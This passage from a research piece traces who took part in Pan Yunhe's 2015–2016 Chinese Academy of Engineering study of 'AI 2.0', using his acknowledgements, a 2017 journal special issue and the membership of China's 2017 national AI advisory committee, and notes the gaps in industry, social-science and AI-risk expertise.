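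Pan's early research was in computer-aided design and computer art. From 1986 to 1988 he was a visiting scholar at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Los Angeles, according to the biography in his 2026 book. His supervisor was Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon, an AI researcher and Turing Award winner. Pan's practical work included software for textile patterns, product design and digital libraries.

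He was president of Zhejiang University in Hangzhou from 1995 to 2006 and executive vice president of the CAE from 2006 to 2014. He had left the academy's management by the time the AI study began, but he could still draw on colleagues from both institutions, and most of the people he thanked in 2016 came from one of the two.

### The people Pan thanked

In his December 2016 article, Pan wrote that he could not have completed the work without Xu Kuangdi and Zhou Ji. He also thanked eight people for "many constructive conversations".

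| Person | Main institution at the time | Field | On the 2017 advisory committee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu Kuangdi | CAE (former president) | Metallurgy | No |
| Zhou Ji | CAE (president) | Mechanical engineering | No |
| Li Wei | Beihang University | Software and logic | Yes |
| Gao Wen | Peking University | Video coding and computer vision | Yes |
| Zheng Nanning | Xi'an Jiaotong University | Computer vision and pattern recognition | Yes |
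| Wu Cheng | Tsinghua University | Automation and computer-integrated manufacturing | Yes |
| Li Bohu | China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state company | Simulation and smart manufacturing | Yes |
| Chen Zuoning | National Research Centre of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology | Supercomputing | No |
| Chen Chun | Zhejiang University | Computer applications and big data | Yes |
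| Zhuang Yueting | Zhejiang University | Cross-media search and digital libraries | No |

Xu and Zhou probably helped mainly by building support inside the academy and the government. Zhou also had a professional interest in the subject. In his 2018 slides for the Chinese Academy of Engineering, he described manufacturing as moving from digital factories to networked ones, and then to a "new generation" of intelligent ones.

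Pan also thanked Li Renhan of the CAE, and Wu Fei and Siliang Tang of Zhejiang University, for data. He thanked Li Renhan again in his editorial of early 2017, for "great support", so Li may have been the academy's main staff contact for the work. Zhuang and Wu Fei had already worked with Pan on the 2008 method for searching across media. Pan seems to have gone to senior academicians across the country for advice and to his own university for much of the detailed work.

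The eight people in the conversations had a narrow range of expertise. All but Zhuang were academicians, six from the CAE's division of information and electronic engineering and one, Li Wei, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Adding Pan, Xu and Zhou would just bring the group to the CAE's 2025 minimum for a major project, which is ten academicians from three divisions. It would reach three divisions only because Xu and Zhou came from other branches of engineering. If a similar rule applied in 2015, the formal team probably included people whom Pan did not name.

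Thanks for a conversation are also weak evidence of membership, since some of the eight may only have commented on Pan's ideas.

### Six topics and seven reviews

The evidence is firmer for one member of the expert committee that began drafting the AI strategy in September 2016. Fudan University reported that Feng Jianfeng, the dean of its institute for brain-inspired intelligence, had joined the committee's group on big-data AI. The committee intended to cover six topics, so it probably had a group for each, although Fudan's notice mentions only Feng's.

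A few months later the same topics appeared in *Frontiers of Information Technology & Electronic Engineering*, whose editor-in-chief was Pan. Its January 2017 special issue on AI 2.0 contained six reviews and five research papers. A seventh review, on hybrid intelligence, followed in the next issue.

| Topic in September 2016 | Lead author of the matching review | Academicians among the authors |
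|---|---|---|
| Big-data AI | Zhuang Yueting, Zhejiang University | Chen Chun, Pan Yunhe |
| Crowd intelligence | Li Wei, Beihang University | Li Wei |
| Perception and cross-media reasoning | Peng Yuxin (cross-media) and Tian Yonghong (perception), both of Peking University | Gao Wen, on both reviews |
| Hybrid intelligence | Zheng Nanning, Xi'an Jiaotong University | Zheng Nanning |
| Autonomous unmanned systems | Zhang Tao, Tsinghua University | Wu Cheng |
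| New applications | Li Bohu (manufacturing only) | Li Bohu |

Of the eight people whom Pan thanked for conversations, all but Chen Zuoning wrote or co-wrote at least one of these reviews. All six reviews in the special issue have manuscript numbers from 2016, which suggests that the teams submitted them within four months of the September meeting. Li Wei's alone is 29 pages long, so to finish in that time the teams may have reused material they had prepared for the CAE or the ministry.

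The reviews give some idea of what each team could contribute. In their review of big data, *Challenges and opportunities*, Zhuang, Wu and Chen (2017) took up Pan's aim of joining machine learning with human knowledge, including logical rules. They expected this to move AI from single tasks towards more general abilities. In *Hybrid-augmented intelligence*, Zheng, Liu and Ren (2017) were more doubtful about what machines could do alone, arguing that none could completely replace people because human problems are too uncertain and open-ended. They proposed keeping a person involved in the machine's decisions or building a model of human thinking into the machine.

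The other reviews were closer to surveys of existing technology, judging by the summaries in Pan's editorial. Li Wei's team sorted crowd-intelligence platforms into four categories and explained how crowd intelligence differed from ordinary crowdsourcing. Peng's team covered ways to represent and reason about mixed media, and Tian's covered sight, hearing and speech. Zhang's covered vehicles, drones, service robots, space and marine robots, and unmanned workshops. Three of the five research papers also dealt with crowds or swarms, and the other two were about self-driving cars and cooperation between software agents.

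Writing a review suggests a role in the CAE study but does not prove it. Pan's editorial never mentions the study. Feng, the only documented member of the big-data group, did not co-write the big-data review, which came entirely from Zhejiang University. The author lists therefore omit at least one expert who took part in the drafting, and they may include junior researchers who had no part in it. Even Feng's place on the drafting committee doesn't establish that he had worked on the CAE's own study.

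### The overlap with the national advisory committee

The membership of the national advisory committee of November 2017 is the best evidence that this circle kept its influence. Murphy, who compiled profiles of the committee's 27 members for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists 17 academicians, three researchers, two professors and five people from industry. Pan and six of the eight people he had thanked for conversations made up about a quarter of the committee. Each of the seven reviews had at least one author who later joined the committee, but only three of the seven lead authors did.

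The first six names after Pan are Chen Chun, Li Wei, Gao Wen, Zheng Nanning, Wu Cheng and Li Bohu. In that order, the reviews that they each wrote or co-wrote match the six topics of September 2016 as Fudan University listed them. The names aren't in alphabetical order, or in order of seniority, since Chen Chun had become an academician only in 2015. The State Council's plan put cross-media intelligence before crowd intelligence, so the order seems to come from the earlier work. The most likely explanation is that each of the six had been responsible for one topic. No known document confirms this, but the matching order is stronger evidence of how the work was organised than the acknowledgements or the reviews alone.

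The other 20 members broadened the committee beyond Pan's circle. One of them, the planner Wu Zhiqiang, had taken part in the intelligent-city study. Huang Ru and Liu Ming were chip specialists, Cao Xuetao was an immunologist and Zhao Chunjiang worked on agricultural technology. The ministry apparently kept the people behind the six topics and added expertise they lacked.

Membership of the committee is better evidence of a person's standing than of their power over policy. Besides the launch, Murphy found Chinese media reports of only one event that the whole committee attended, a work conference in February 2019. A separate office with representatives of 15 ministries and commissions was responsible for promoting the plan. Some members may have advised officials privately, but there is little public record of the committee's work.

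### Who was missing?

None of the people Pan thanked worked for an internet company. Li Bohu worked in industry, but for a state aerospace group. This gap is striking because many of Pan's examples of progress came from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Baidu, which had the data and a large share of the engineers. One reason may be that academicians lead CAE studies and few company researchers hold that title. Companies may also have advised the expert groups without any public record of it.

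Companies were more visible later. The five industry members of the 2017 committee came from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, the speech-recognition company iFlytek and Horizon Robotics, which designs chips for cars. In 2020 *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China*, an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, acknowledged support from the CAE's "AI 2.0 in China" project. According to *A Panorama of AI in China*, an account by the University of Science and Technology of China, the article brought together the views of academic and commercial organisations.

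None of the known participants in 2016 was a social scientist, and none of the six topics was about law, employment or ethics. The national plan covered all three, so its drafters probably got help from people outside this group. The 2017 committee had one social scientist among its 27 members, Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University. That is very few for a technology that the government expected to change the whole economy.

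None of the known participants specialised in AI risk, meaning serious accidents, misuse or the loss of human control. This is unsurprising, because the field was small everywhere in 2016, particularly in China. The engineers did pay attention to reliability. Zheng and colleagues cited early research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to fool a neural network, and work on how far people trust automated systems. But these are problems with particular systems, and none of the known participants had an obvious professional reason to ask whether a national drive to build more capable AI could itself be dangerous.

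The study also had no separate topic for chips or basic software. Chen Zuoning, the supercomputing specialist, came closest to covering them. In 2021, a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering published a series on making China's AI secure and less dependent on foreign technology. One article in the series set goals for AI hardware and software for 2025 and 2035, and recommended more research money and including both in top-level national plans. By then, American restrictions on chip sales had made China's weakness in this area much harder to ignore.

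### The English book

Springer published the study's English book on 9 June 2026, and Pan edited it for a series on Chinese science and technology. It has seven chapters:

1. The development and challenges of new-generation AI
2. Big-data intelligence
3. Collective intelligence, from the perspective of complex systems
4. Cross-media intelligence
5. Human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence
6. Intelligent autonomous unmanned systems
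7. Applications of AI

Li Wei's 2017 review discussed crowd intelligence mainly through internet platforms, whereas Pan's book approaches it through complex systems, in which many interacting parts produce behaviour that none of them has alone. The only 2017 review of applications was about manufacturing, and the book adds cities, agriculture, healthcare and education.

Booksellers' descriptions list Pan as the editor but don't list the chapter authors, so they identify no further participants. Chapter bylines would normally identify the contributors, but they would have to be checked against records from 2015 and 2016, because Pan could have recruited new authors in the decade between the study and the book.
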